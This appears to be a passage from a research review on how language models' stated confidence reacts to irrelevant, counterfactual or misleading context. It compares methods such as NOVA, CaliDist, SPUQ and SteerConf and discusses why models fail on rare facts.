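Counterfactual passages did by far the most damage, raising ECE about fivefold and lowering AUROC to chance. Liu and colleagues charted average confidence for two of the collections, Natural Questions and Bamboogle (a small set of multi-step questions), and found that it stayed close to its level with the gold passage alone. Most of the extra calibration error therefore probably arose because the models became less accurate without becoming much less confident.

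Irrelevant and related passages raised average confidence on those two collections, although they gave no grounds for higher confidence. The harm to calibration depended on the model. Two irrelevant passages added 0.07 to Llama's ECE but only 0.01 to DeepSeek's. They lowered AUROC more clearly, by 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for DeepSeek.

The counterfactual test is hard because it includes two false passages and only one true one. The effect is worst on StrategyQA, where the questions are yes-or-no and both false passages must therefore support the same wrong answer. A reader who trusted all three passages equally and knew nothing else would choose that answer. With the true passage first, Llama's AUROC on StrategyQA was 0.290, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones.

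Calibration was poor with real search results too. Four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had average ECEs between 0.41 and 0.58 when they answered from three passages retrieved from Wikipedia. With a plain prompt, their ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.68 without retrieval to between 0.42 and 0.52 with BM25, a keyword search method. Noisy passages can therefore lead to worse calibration than a clean passage but better calibration than no passages.

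### When irrelevant text lowers confidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that irrelevant text usually lowers confidence. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o against Bayesian epistemology, a theory that treats beliefs as probabilities and describes how evidence should change them. In this theory, evidence E is irrelevant to a claim H, given background knowledge θ, exactly when

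P(H | E, θ) = P(H | θ)

To create irrelevant evidence, they gave the model a question together with the evidence for a different question from the same collection. They compared the results with those for the question alone:

| Model and questions | Confidence, no evidence | Confidence, irrelevant evidence | Accuracy, no evidence | Accuracy, irrelevant evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, science | 85.1% | 71.4% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
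| GPT-3.5, trivia | 82.7% | 69.0% | 84.6% | 69.8% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 74.0% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, science | 92.5% | 86.1% | 73.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 91.5% | 87.8% | 94.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 92.4% | 89.0% | 24.0% | 19.5% |

Liu and colleagues added irrelevant passages to a gold passage, whereas Kim and colleagues gave the model only irrelevant evidence. A model could grow more confident when irrelevant text surrounds a passage that answers the question, and less confident when irrelevant text is all it has.

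Liu and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE was 0.273 when it received only irrelevant passages and 0.538 when it received no passages. Irrelevant text can hardly have made the answers much more accurate, so the model was probably much less confident. The comparison is rough because the two figures may come from different prompts. ECE also rose on one of the four collections.

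The choice of confidence measure explains little of the disagreement. Both studies used stated confidence, and Kim and colleagues found a similar fall in token probabilities, though not in agreement among samples. The models and prompts may matter more. Kim and colleagues tested commercial models with a prompt that asked for an answer and its probability at once, while Liu and colleagues tested small open models that reasoned first. Running both comparisons on the same model with the same prompt would show how much of the difference comes from the gold passage, but neither study did this.

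Lower confidence was sometimes appropriate in Kim and colleagues' tests. On science and trivia questions, irrelevant text lowered both GPT-3.5's accuracy and its confidence by about 14 points, so its average overconfidence barely changed. The Bayesian rule applies to confidence in a fixed claim, whereas these averages cover whatever answers the model gave. In one example from the paper, a question about which organelles turn food into energy comes with a passage about flat tyres. The model answers "tire" with 10% confidence, and it should have little confidence in that answer.

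Evidence from an entirely different field affected the models less than evidence from the same field. This makes the rise in confidence in Liu and colleagues' test more surprising, because their irrelevant passages came from unrelated subjects.

Results for contradictory evidence also differ between studies. Kim and colleagues added negated versions of half the gold sentences to the gold evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by no more than one point on any collection, and its confidence by no more than about three. True sentences outnumbered false ones in this test, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' test, but equal numbers of each did no harm on the science questions either. A negated sentence may also mislead a model less than a detailed story with a different answer.

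GPT-3.5 on mathematics was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 77.7%, but its confidence fell only from 99.8% to 94.9%. It could solve just 7.8% of these problems without the evidence, so it had little knowledge of its own to help it spot a false step. The small models in Liu and colleagues' study may often have had similarly little knowledge to draw on.

### NOVA's rules

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how passages should affect a model. Write f(q, P) for the answer and confidence that a model gives to question q with passages P, and ∅ for no passages:

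- Conflict independence: if P includes a counterfactual passage, the model should rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from training. Then f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅).
- Noise invariance: removing the irrelevant passages from P should leave f(q, P) about the same.
- Parametric fallback: if P includes no gold passage, the model should again answer from its own knowledge, so that f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅).

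A model can't apply these rules directly because it isn't told which passages are true. Instead, the prompt has the model label a passage "highly relevant" if it suggests any answer, right or wrong. If there is only one such passage, or if there are several and they agree, the model answers from what they say. If there are none, or if they contradict one another, it answers from its own knowledge.

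This version detects disagreement between passages, not falsehood. A single counterfactual passage, or several that agree, would go undetected, and the model would follow them. Without NOVA's training, Llama-3.1-8B was severely miscalibrated when it received only counterfactual passages, with an average ECE of 0.777. NOVA's training examples don't cover this case, because every set that includes a counterfactual passage also includes the gold one.

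### How the training data are made

The training questions come from HotpotQA. Each appears with three passages in one of three combinations: the gold passage with at least one counterfactual, the gold passage with related or irrelevant ones, or only related and irrelevant ones. The model to be trained writes 16 responses to each prompt. In each response, it labels the passages, applies the rules, and states an answer and its confidence. This produces 96,000 responses per model.

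A program then filters the responses. Of Llama-3.1-8B's responses, 78,200 had a readable format, 35,255 of those also labelled the passages correctly, and 28,790 of those showed signs of applying the rules. The check for rule-following looks for terms such as "rules" and "Step 4", so it doesn't test whether the model's reasoning was sound. For each prompt, the program keeps the response with the lowest Brier score. The dataset was then limited to questions that survived for all four models and balanced across the three combinations, which left 1,945 examples. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce these responses.

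The Brier score encourages honest confidence when a model is scored on all its answers, but the Brier step weakens this incentive because the program selects the best of several responses after seeing which were right. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. A response with a stated confidence of 50% has a penalty of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. A response with a stated confidence of 90% has a penalty of only 0.01 if it is right, so the program selects it instead. The selected examples can therefore make the model look better at foreseeing its errors than it is, which may account for some of the miscalibration that remains after training.

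### What the training achieved

Liu and colleagues compared NOVA with a plain prompt, with the rules given only in the prompt, and with label-only training. The last of these used the same answers and confidence figures but left out the written reasoning. Each cell gives ECE and then AUROC, averaged over the four collections with three passages per question:

| Model | Plain prompt | Rules in prompt | Label-only training | NOVA |
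|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 / 0.605 | 0.314 / 0.667 | 0.353 / 0.686 | 0.266 / 0.751 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 / 0.730 | 0.323 / 0.697 | 0.315 / 0.722 | 0.264 / 0.768 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 / 0.657 | 0.373 / 0.615 | 0.440 / 0.603 | 0.311 / 0.679 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 / 0.654 | 0.388 / 0.571 | 0.517 / 0.573 | 0.344 / 0.723 |

NOVA cut ECE by an average of 10.9 percentage points compared with the plain prompt. With five passages per question instead of three, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle, it cut ECE by 8.0 points. With passages from Contriever, a search method that matches meaning, average ECE fell from 0.49 to 0.30 (a 39% reduction). This was the largest improvement, and it came with real search results even though the training passages were mostly synthetic. Even so, the trained models had an ECE of 0.26 to 0.34, so their confidence was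 still far from their accuracy.

Putting the rules in the prompt, without any training, produced about half of the 10.9-point gain. But the prompt alone lowered AUROC for three of the four models, while NOVA raised it for all four.

Label-only training helped the two ordinary chat models and made both DeepSeek models worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from reasoning about noise. But label-only training also teaches a reasoning model to answer without reasoning, and that alone could make it worse. A fairer control would train on reasoning that doesn't mention the rules.

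Another test grouped questions by how many passages suggested an answer, then replaced the plain-prompt answers with NOVA's in one group at a time. ECE fell whichever group was replaced, so the improvement was not confined to one situation. The test doesn't show what training without one of the rules would achieve.

For the two reasoning models, agreement among repeated answers was better calibrated than NOVA's stated confidence. Without any training, it had an average ECE of 0.190 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.170 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, well below NOVA's ECE for either model. NOVA's stated confidence was better calibrated for Llama and Qwen2.5. NOVA also takes less compute to run, because it needs only one response per question.

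### What the conflict rule discards

For the question about Kang, Llama-3.1-8B received the gold passage and two counterfactual passages naming the planets Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. With a plain prompt, it answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After NOVA training, it identified the conflict, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence.

Liu and colleagues present this as a success, and the lower confidence is much more appropriate. But no passage mentions Xenon Prime. Picking at random from the three named planets would have given the model a one-in-three chance of being right, so even passages that contradict one another can narrow the choice.

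The conflict rule discards more information when some sources are more reliable than others. Suppose a model has no idea which of two answers is right. A reference work that is right 90% of the time supports the first, and a forum post that is right 60% of the time supports the second. If their errors are independent, weighing the sources by reliability gives the first answer about 86% confidence, while the conflict rule leaves it at 50%. Ignoring the evidence loses no information only when both sides are equally strong.

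Models do respond to cues about reliability. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o more and less reliable versions of evidence for the right answer, varying its source, level of detail, date and whether it came from an experiment. Stated confidence was significantly higher with the more reliable versions. The experiment did not test the harder question of whether the models would weigh two conflicting sources correctly.

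Liu and colleagues accept that contradictory passages may contain the right answer and that a model's own knowledge may be out of date, especially on rare or changing subjects. But they intend the rule as a cautious fallback for calibration, not as a way to find the truth in every conflict. They argue that a model often can't tell which source is correct and should avoid high confidence when it can't. They report that the fallback didn't reduce accuracy in their tests.

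That defence is reasonable for their synthetic passages, which give few clues about reliability, but weaker for real documents with known authors and dates. The claim about accuracy also needs qualifying, because average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points for three models but fell by about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. These averages cover all the questions, so they don't show what happened when passages conflicted. A less drastic rule could keep the best-supported answer and lower only the confidence.

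### Larger models

NOVA's tests stop at 8 billion parameters. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven models, some of them much larger, on 11 datasets with three kinds of distractor: a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a "hard negative", which a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. On MuSiQue, four of the models had these scores:

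| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 72.3 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 69.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 70.0 | 68.0 | 60.4 | 16.2 |

Larger models are only partly protected against distractors. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score without distractors, and random documents barely changed it, but hard negatives lowered it by 50 points. The scores of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b fell far less with hard negatives. These models are from 2025, so the results don't show how the strongest current systems would do.

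Lee and colleagues measured entropy, the uncertainty over the next token, as they added up to ten hard negatives. Entropy rose steadily, which they interpret as falling confidence. This seems to conflict with NOVA, where related and irrelevant passages raised stated confidence, but both results could hold for the same model, because a model can have high entropy while reasoning and then state high confidence. The rise in entropy may also partly reflect longer responses. Lee and colleagues found that distractors similar to the question lengthen responses, and their score averages the ten most uncertain tokens in each response. A longer response has more chances to contain very uncertain tokens, which would raise that average.

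In the same study, giving a model tools such as a search function and a calculator improved its scores on clean prompts but lowered them on prompts with distractors.

### Search tools and the confidence of agents

An AI agent that searches the web gathers its own distractors. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, tested whether access to a tool makes a model more confident in its mistakes. They ran Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with a prompt that let it use a tool, and after reinforcement learning in tool use. To compare like with like, they measured average stated confidence only on questions that it got wrong in all three conditions:

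| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool through prompt | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| Running code, AIME 2024 | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Running code, MATH-500 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code on mathematics problems made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that feedback explains the difference. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search almost always returns some text, which may raise the model's confidence even when the text doesn't contain the answer. The two tools were used for different kinds of questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether feedback caused the difference.

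Search can make a model more confident in its wrong answers without worsening its overall calibration, because it also makes more answers right. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without tools to 43.1% with trained search. If the model was at least as confident in its right answers as in its wrong ones, its average overconfidence was over 70 points without search, compared with an ECE of 0.528 with trained search. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose only from 18.7% to 27.4%, the same estimate shows little change.

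The quality of the search results also matters. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions, the trained search model was right 34.8% of the time with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had an ECE of 0.610. With live web search, it was right 76.2% of the time, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 24 points.

The effect of search can also vary by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026) tested forecasting agents and found that search helped consistently on macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics and on science and technology. The paper suggests this may be because public web pages contain more of the useful information for some subjects than for others.

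To reduce overconfidence, Xuan and colleagues changed the training reward. They first tried Damani and colleagues' reward, which adds a point for a correct answer to the Brier penalty. It had cost little accuracy in its original tests, but here it cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 43.1% to 22.3%. Their alternative gives a correct answer with stated confidence q

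1 + β · [1 − (1 − q)²]

and a wrong answer −βq². (The two kinds of answer can have different values of β, but the best confidence is the true one only when the values are equal.) If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p + βp² − β(q − p)²

With β = 1, the new reward has an expected value of p + p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance of a correct answer and q is the model's stated confidence. For any given p, it is highest at q = p. Damani and colleagues' older reward lacks the first p, which matters on hard questions. When confidence is accurate, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.13 to the new reward but only 0.03 to the older one. This stronger incentive to find right answers may explain why accuracy held up. On Natural Questions, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 45.5% accuracy, and its ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303. Two other models, of 4 and 7 billion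 parameters, also became better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.272 and 0.238 on the same questions.

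## Using deliberate distraction to correct confidence

NOVA trains a model to discount distracting passages. In *CaliDist*, Jawad and Caragea (2026) instead use distraction as a test. They add misleading hints to a question, see whether the answer changes, and lower the confidence of unstable answers. The method changes neither the model's weights nor its first answer.

Using distraction to correct confidence only works if unstable answers are wrong more often. To check this, Jawad and Caragea tested three open models and one commercial model and grouped their answers by how unstable they were under distraction, where a score of 0 means that no hint changed the answer. Accuracy was often above 80% or 90% for answers scoring 0.2 or less, and it fell sharply as instability rose.

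They liken the pattern to the misinformation effect in psychology, in which misleading information after an event alters people's memory of it. A simpler explanation is that a hint makes the model more likely to choose another option, which is enough to change its answer if it only slightly preferred the original, but not if it strongly preferred it.

### Three ways to distract a model

The method is designed mainly for tasks with a fixed set of options. For every option the model rejected, a program writes at least one distractor in that option's favour, in one of three styles:

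| Style | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Attributes the rejected option to a source | "Wikipedia claims that the answer is (b)" |
| Probe | Suggests the option as a question | "Do you think the answer could be (b)?" |
| Sample corruption | Puts a misleading cue in the question's own material | Adding "This should be the most likely answer" to option (b) |

The program opens each assertion with one of twelve phrases chosen at random, ranging from "I vaguely remember" to "With my 100% confidence".

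A hint for a rejected option is a distractor only if the model's first answer was correct. If the first answer was wrong, one of the rejected options is correct, and the hint for that option suggests the right answer. The test therefore also measures whether the model recognises the right answer when someone suggests it, which may partly explain why unstable answers tend to be wrong.

### From distracted answers to a new confidence

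Suppose a model gives its first answer with 0.90 confidence. In four runs with deliberate distraction, it switches to other answers twice, with confidence 0.80 and 0.70, and keeps its first answer twice, with confidence 0.85 and 0.80.

Prediction instability, μ, adds up the confidence of the runs that switched and divides by the number of all runs, k:

μ = (0.80 + 0.70) / 4 = 0.375

A confident switch therefore counts for more than a hesitant one. Confidence instability, δ, is the gap between the first confidence and the average over the distracted runs, whichever answers they gave:

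δ = |0.90 − 0.7875| = 0.1125

The raw reliability score combines the two:

λ_raw = (1 − μ) / (δ + ε) = 0.625 / 0.1125 ≈ 5.6

Here ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹⁰, that prevents division by zero. The program then rescales the score to between 0 and 10, using the lowest and highest scores in a validation set of 200 labelled questions. If those were 0 and 20, the example's score would become λ = 2.8. Finally, an S-shaped curve turns λ into a factor that multiplies the first confidence:

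new confidence = p / (1 + e^(−β(λ − α)))

The program sets α, the midpoint of the curve, and β, its steepness, to minimize the Brier score on the validation set. With α = 2 and β = 1, the factor is 0.69 and the new confidence is 0.62.

The formula fails when average confidence doesn't change. If a model starts at 0.90 and then switches answers in every run, each time at 0.90, μ is 0.9 but δ is zero. The raw score is 0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰, or one billion, far above the score in the example, where half the runs kept the first answer. Exact ties are rare with token probabilities but likely with stated confidence, since models mostly state multiples of five.

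A single very steady answer can also push the other scaled scores close to zero. If the highest raw score in the validation set were 1,000 instead of 20, the example's raw score of 5.6 would become 0.06 out of 10.

### Results on six models

Jawad and Caragea used seven benchmarks, with 1,000 test questions from each. They cover inference between sentences (MNLI and the scientific MSciNLI), paraphrase detection (PPDB), common sense (HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA), topic classification (Yahoo Answers) and algebra (AQuA-RAT). The headline result is a fall in average ECE from 23% to 7%, but the gain depended heavily on how they read the confidence. The table gives average ECE with assertion-style distractors:

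| Model | Token probability | Same, temperature scaling | Same, CaliDist | Stated confidence | Same, CaliDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.152 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 0.180 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.263 | 0.241 | 0.038 | 0.148 | 0.070 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.162 | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.186 | 0.118 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.351 | 0.324 | 0.046 | 0.229 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.206 | – | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.122 |
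| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.175 | – | 0.043 | 0.127 | 0.130 |

(The open models' averages cover all seven benchmarks for token probability and five for stated confidence. The commercial models' averages cover three.)

CaliDist brought every model's average ECE below 0.05 when it used token probabilities. When it used stated confidence, it helped the four open models but not the two commercial ones. The other two distractor styles gave similar results. CaliDist also had a lower average ECE than three measures of agreement among 15 ordinary samples, whose averages ranged from 0.16 to 0.36 depending on the model.

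The curve's parameters, α and β, need to be fitted, because leaving them at their default values of 0 and 1 gave much higher ECE for both Llama and Qwen. Defining δ by the lowest distracted confidence instead of the average also gave worse results. Values of α and β fitted on MNLI or CommonsenseQA still improved on uncalibrated confidence in harder tasks, so a user may not need new labels for every task.

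### How much the distraction contributes

CaliDist fits its curve on 200 labelled answers, whereas the agreement measures had none to learn from, so some of its advantage must come from those labels. On MSciNLI, for example, Qwen3-8B's ECE and Brier score were both 0.386, which implies that it gave nearly every answer close to 100% confidence and was right about 61% of the time. Assigning 61% to every answer, without using distractors, would give a Brier score of about 0.237, compared with CaliDist's 0.228. By the same estimate, lowering confidence by a fixed amount for each benchmark would account for about nine-tenths of Qwen's improvement in Brier score across the seven benchmarks.

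Temperature scaling had access to labels but barely improved calibration for Qwen and Gemma. A well-fitted temperature should remove most general overconfidence, so this baseline was probably poorly fitted. On Llama, where it worked properly, its average Brier score was 0.182, compared with 0.180 for CaliDist.

Jawad and Caragea ran a fairer comparison on two benchmarks, giving isotonic regression and vector scaling (which adjusts each option's score separately) the same 200 labels. On PPDB with Llama, isotonic regression reached an ECE of 0.043, vector scaling 0.037 and CaliDist 0.025. But the main results list 0.070 for CaliDist with the same model, benchmark and distractor style, which would make it the worst of the three. On MNLI, Llama's ECE was already 0.028, so there was almost nothing to correct.

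Ranking gives better evidence that distraction adds something, because a flat discount cannot change it. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose on all four benchmarks tested:

| Benchmark | Token probability | CaliDist |
|---|---|---|
| MSciNLI | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.700 | 0.776 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.606 | 0.707 |
| PPDB | 0.541 | 0.640 |

These gains are useful, but many wrong answers still rank above right ones. CaliDist did less well on GSM8K, where the model produces a number instead of choosing an option. Llama's ECE with CaliDist was 0.055, slightly better than the 0.061 for agreement among samples, but its Brier score was much worse, at 0.141 against 0.078. Part of that difference may come from accuracy, since the agreement method takes a majority vote and CaliDist keeps the first answer.

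The number of model calls grows with the number of options. A task with c options needs 1 + (c − 1) · m calls, where m is the number of distractors per rejected option. For the four options of MSciNLI, that is four calls with m = 1. Jawad and Caragea count three, leaving out the first answer, and report about five times fewer tokens than 15 ordinary samples. With the first call included, the method uses about three times fewer. The assertion results above used m = 2, which means 19 calls per question for the ten categories of Yahoo Answers, even though the method is supposed to need less computation than 15 samples.

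### Underconfidence and stubborn errors

CaliDist is aimed at overconfidence. Its scaling factor is never greater than one, so it can lower confidence but never raise it. Jawad and Caragea describe their curve as mathematically equivalent to Platt scaling, which can also raise confidence, but this is true only of the factor, which they then multiply by the initial confidence.

As a result, the ECE of Gemini 2.0 Flash's stated confidence on HellaSwag stayed at 0.226 after correction with all three distractor styles. Gemini's token-probability results imply that it got about 90% of these questions right, so an error that large almost certainly means it was underconfident. The fitted curve could do no better than leave its stated confidence unchanged.

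A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer is a different problem, because it looks reliable. The paper addresses this by measuring confidence instability, which detects when a model keeps its answer but loses confidence. In one of the paper's illustrations, average confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.4 under distraction while the answer mostly stays the same, and the method lowers the final confidence to 0.41. But a wrong answer still gets the highest reliability score if distraction changes neither the answer nor the model's confidence in it.

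Such errors may be common when a question lacks a needed fact. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on questions that depend on a missing definition. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, disagreement among ten samples ranked wrong answers above right ones with an AUROC of only 0.616, and stated confidence did no better. When the missing definition gave a common word a new meaning, the AUROC for disagreement was 0.557. These tests did not include misleading hints, but a model that confidently answers using a word's usual meaning may well give the same answer despite such hints.

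Wrong answers that don't change under distraction mainly harm ranking. The fitted curve can stop below 1, so that confidence in the unchanged answers matches their accuracy as a group, but it doesn't separate the wrong ones from the correct ones.

### When the hint is evidence

Jawad and Caragea call their distractors irrelevant or misleading and regard changing an answer because of one as a flaw in the model's reasoning. But "Wikipedia claims the answer is (b)" is testimony, and a rational reader might partly believe it. Suppose a model is 70% confident in the first of two options, and a source that is right 80% of the time names the second. If their errors are independent, the probability of the first option should fall to

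(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37%

so the model should switch. A model that started at 90% should keep its answer but drop to 69%, and CaliDist would count that drop as confidence instability.

This objection undermines the interpretation more than the method. A rational model switches when the source is more reliable than its own judgement, so a switch still indicates that its confidence was not very high. But the result also depends on how much weight the model gives the source, which has nothing to do with the question. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) measured how often four models abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. The models switched 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to an expert, but only 12.5% when it attributed it to a majority. CaliDist chooses its sources at random, so some answers face a much harder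 test than others.

Two features of the experiments partly answer the objection. First, the prompts say that the hint is only for reference and that the model should rely on its own reasoning, so a model that follows the hint is also ignoring an instruction. Second, probes, which assert nothing, worked nearly as well as assertions, with an average ECE over the four open models of 0.049 compared with 0.043.

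It is unclear whether any of these hints would change a much stronger model's answers. The open models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters, and Jawad and Caragea leave larger ones to future work. If a model ignores every hint, its answers all look equally stable, and CaliDist has little information for adjusting its confidence. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Distraction*, report that distractions built from fixed templates have limited effect on contemporary models, so they search for distractions tailored to each model. However, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found that irrelevant text in a prompt can change individual answers even when average accuracy stays steady, and CaliDist relies on those individual changes.

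### Paraphrases and instructions instead of hints

SPUQ (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method, avoids the problem of testimony by rewording the question. A paraphrase gives the model no new evidence, so a change of answer is harder to justify. In the paper's example, GPT-3 gave 92% probability to the wrong answer, "No", when asked whether Jay-Z will reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar. Four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", so SPUQ set the confidence at 50%.

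SPUQ can also add meaningless characters, change the system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) or raise the temperature, which makes the model's word choice more random. Its confidence score is the share of new answers that match the original, with answers to closer paraphrases of the prompt counting for more. Across five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, SPUQ cut ECE by about half on average compared with earlier methods, and the benefit levelled off at about five altered prompts.

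Jawad and Caragea report a much lower ECE than SPUQ's on CommonsenseQA: 0.047 against 0.127 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.016 against 0.115 for Qwen3-8B. This again compares a fitted curve with raw agreement. Their SPUQ figures for AQuA-RAT are identical for the two models, which is probably a copying error.

SteerConf changes the instructions about confidence and leaves the question alone. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, ask each question five times, telling the model to be anything from very cautious to very confident. The final confidence is

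(average confidence) × (share of runs giving the commonest answer) × 1 / (1 + s)

where s is the standard deviation of the five confidences divided by their average. If the five average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and four of the five answers agree, the result is 0.52.

Zhou and colleagues also tested an earlier method that, like CaliDist, gives the model misleading hints. None of the methods in their comparison fits a correction to labelled answers, so it shows more directly what each kind of disturbance is worth. Each cell gives average ECE and then AUROC over five benchmarks:

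| Method | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated | 0.187 / 0.730 | 0.139 / 0.652 |
| Misleading hints | 0.173 / 0.696 | 0.135 / 0.703 |
| SteerConf | 0.117 / 0.754 | 0.075 / 0.745 |

Misleading hints gave slightly lower calibration error than repeating the prompt. They ranked answers better on LLaMA-3-70B but worse on GPT-3.5. SteerConf had lower calibration error and ranked answers better than misleading hints on both models.

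## Why models fail on rare facts

A model can keep giving a wrong answer despite every hint and rewording because it never learned the right one. Such gaps are common for rarely mentioned subjects and facts.

### Measures of rarity

The most direct measure of a fact's rarity is the number of training documents that contain it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) estimated this by counting the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where the poet Dante was born. The count is approximate. When the researchers read one such document for each of 300 trivia questions, only 33% contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. The method also needs the training data, which many developers keep private, and a lot of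 computing. Finding the names in 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine.

Wikipedia page views are a much easier way to estimate how rare a fact is. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) uses the monthly views of the subject's page. A system can look these up before the model answers, without needing the right answer or access to the training data. It can also count the Wikipedia language editions that have an article on the subject, using the links between those articles. This count should be steadier than page views, which jump when a subject is in the news.

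Both stand-ins measure how popular the subject is, but a popular subject can have obscure facts. Thousands of documents may mention a footballer while only one names his first school. Kandpal and colleagues found that, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer correlated with accuracy.

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) counts a statement as long-tail if a pretrained model gives it a low probability. That definition is awkward for studying calibration because it makes rarity depend on a model's own confidence. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia found no agreed definition. Their own broad definition includes little-used languages, specialist practices and events after a model's training.

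### The first large studies

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of open models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo, on trivia questions and on questions people had typed into Google. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the trivia questions right when about ten documents in its training data were relevant to the question, and over 55% when about 10,000 were.

Two further results count against the explanation that rare questions are simply harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a full collection of web text and once without the documents relevant to a sample of trivia questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that lost many documents but changed little on those that lost few, which the first model already answered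 badly. The second model had about 30% less training, which probably explains some of the fall but not why it was so uneven.

Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of fact, such as a book's author or a person's occupation. They generated the questions from Wikidata, a public database, to include many unpopular subjects. One version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. A GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters answered 15% of those 4,000 correctly, so the larger GPT-3 had little advantage on them.

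The two studies disagree about how much size helps. Kandpal and colleagues found that performance on rare questions improved steadily but slowly as models grew. They estimate that a BLOOM model would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on Google searches with fewer than 100 relevant documents. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 10¹⁵.) The Google searches mostly concern well-known subjects, so even the rare ones may be less obscure than PopQA's hardest questions.

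Both studies found that retrieval helped more. With one retrieved paragraph, a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. Retrieved text sometimes misled large models about popular subjects, so Mallen and colleagues also tried retrieving it only for subjects below a popularity threshold. This improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of running GPT-3.

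### Newer models

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested open models released in 2024 and 2025. The instruction-tuned versions got between 38.2% (Mistral-7B) and 49.2% (Qwen3-14B) of PopQA questions right, compared with 59.6% to 66.8% on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known subjects. PopQA also includes popular subjects, so accuracy on its rarest subjects is probably lower.

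These figures are rough because the paper's results conflict. Its breakdown by dataset implies that tuning raised Mistral-7B's overall accuracy from about 36% to 48%, but its main table shows a fall from 52.3% to 41.6%. The models have at most about 15 billion parameters, while the leading commercial systems are probably far larger and may store many more rare facts.

Models also fail on rare facts outside trivia. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study, MIMIC-RD, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even when the prompt described the relevant signs.

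### Why confidence can stay high

A model can learn what kind of answer a question needs without learning the answer itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Thousands of other birthdays in the training text show that the answer should be a date, but that justifies only about 1 in 365 confidence in any particular date.

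Knowing the type of answer can help a model guess a fact it doesn't know. Mallen and colleagues found that models did well on questions about a subject's country even when the subject was unpopular, apparently by guessing from clues such as names. When asked for a colour, models often gave a common one such as red. If 40% of the things in such questions are red, a model that guesses red should be 40% confident.

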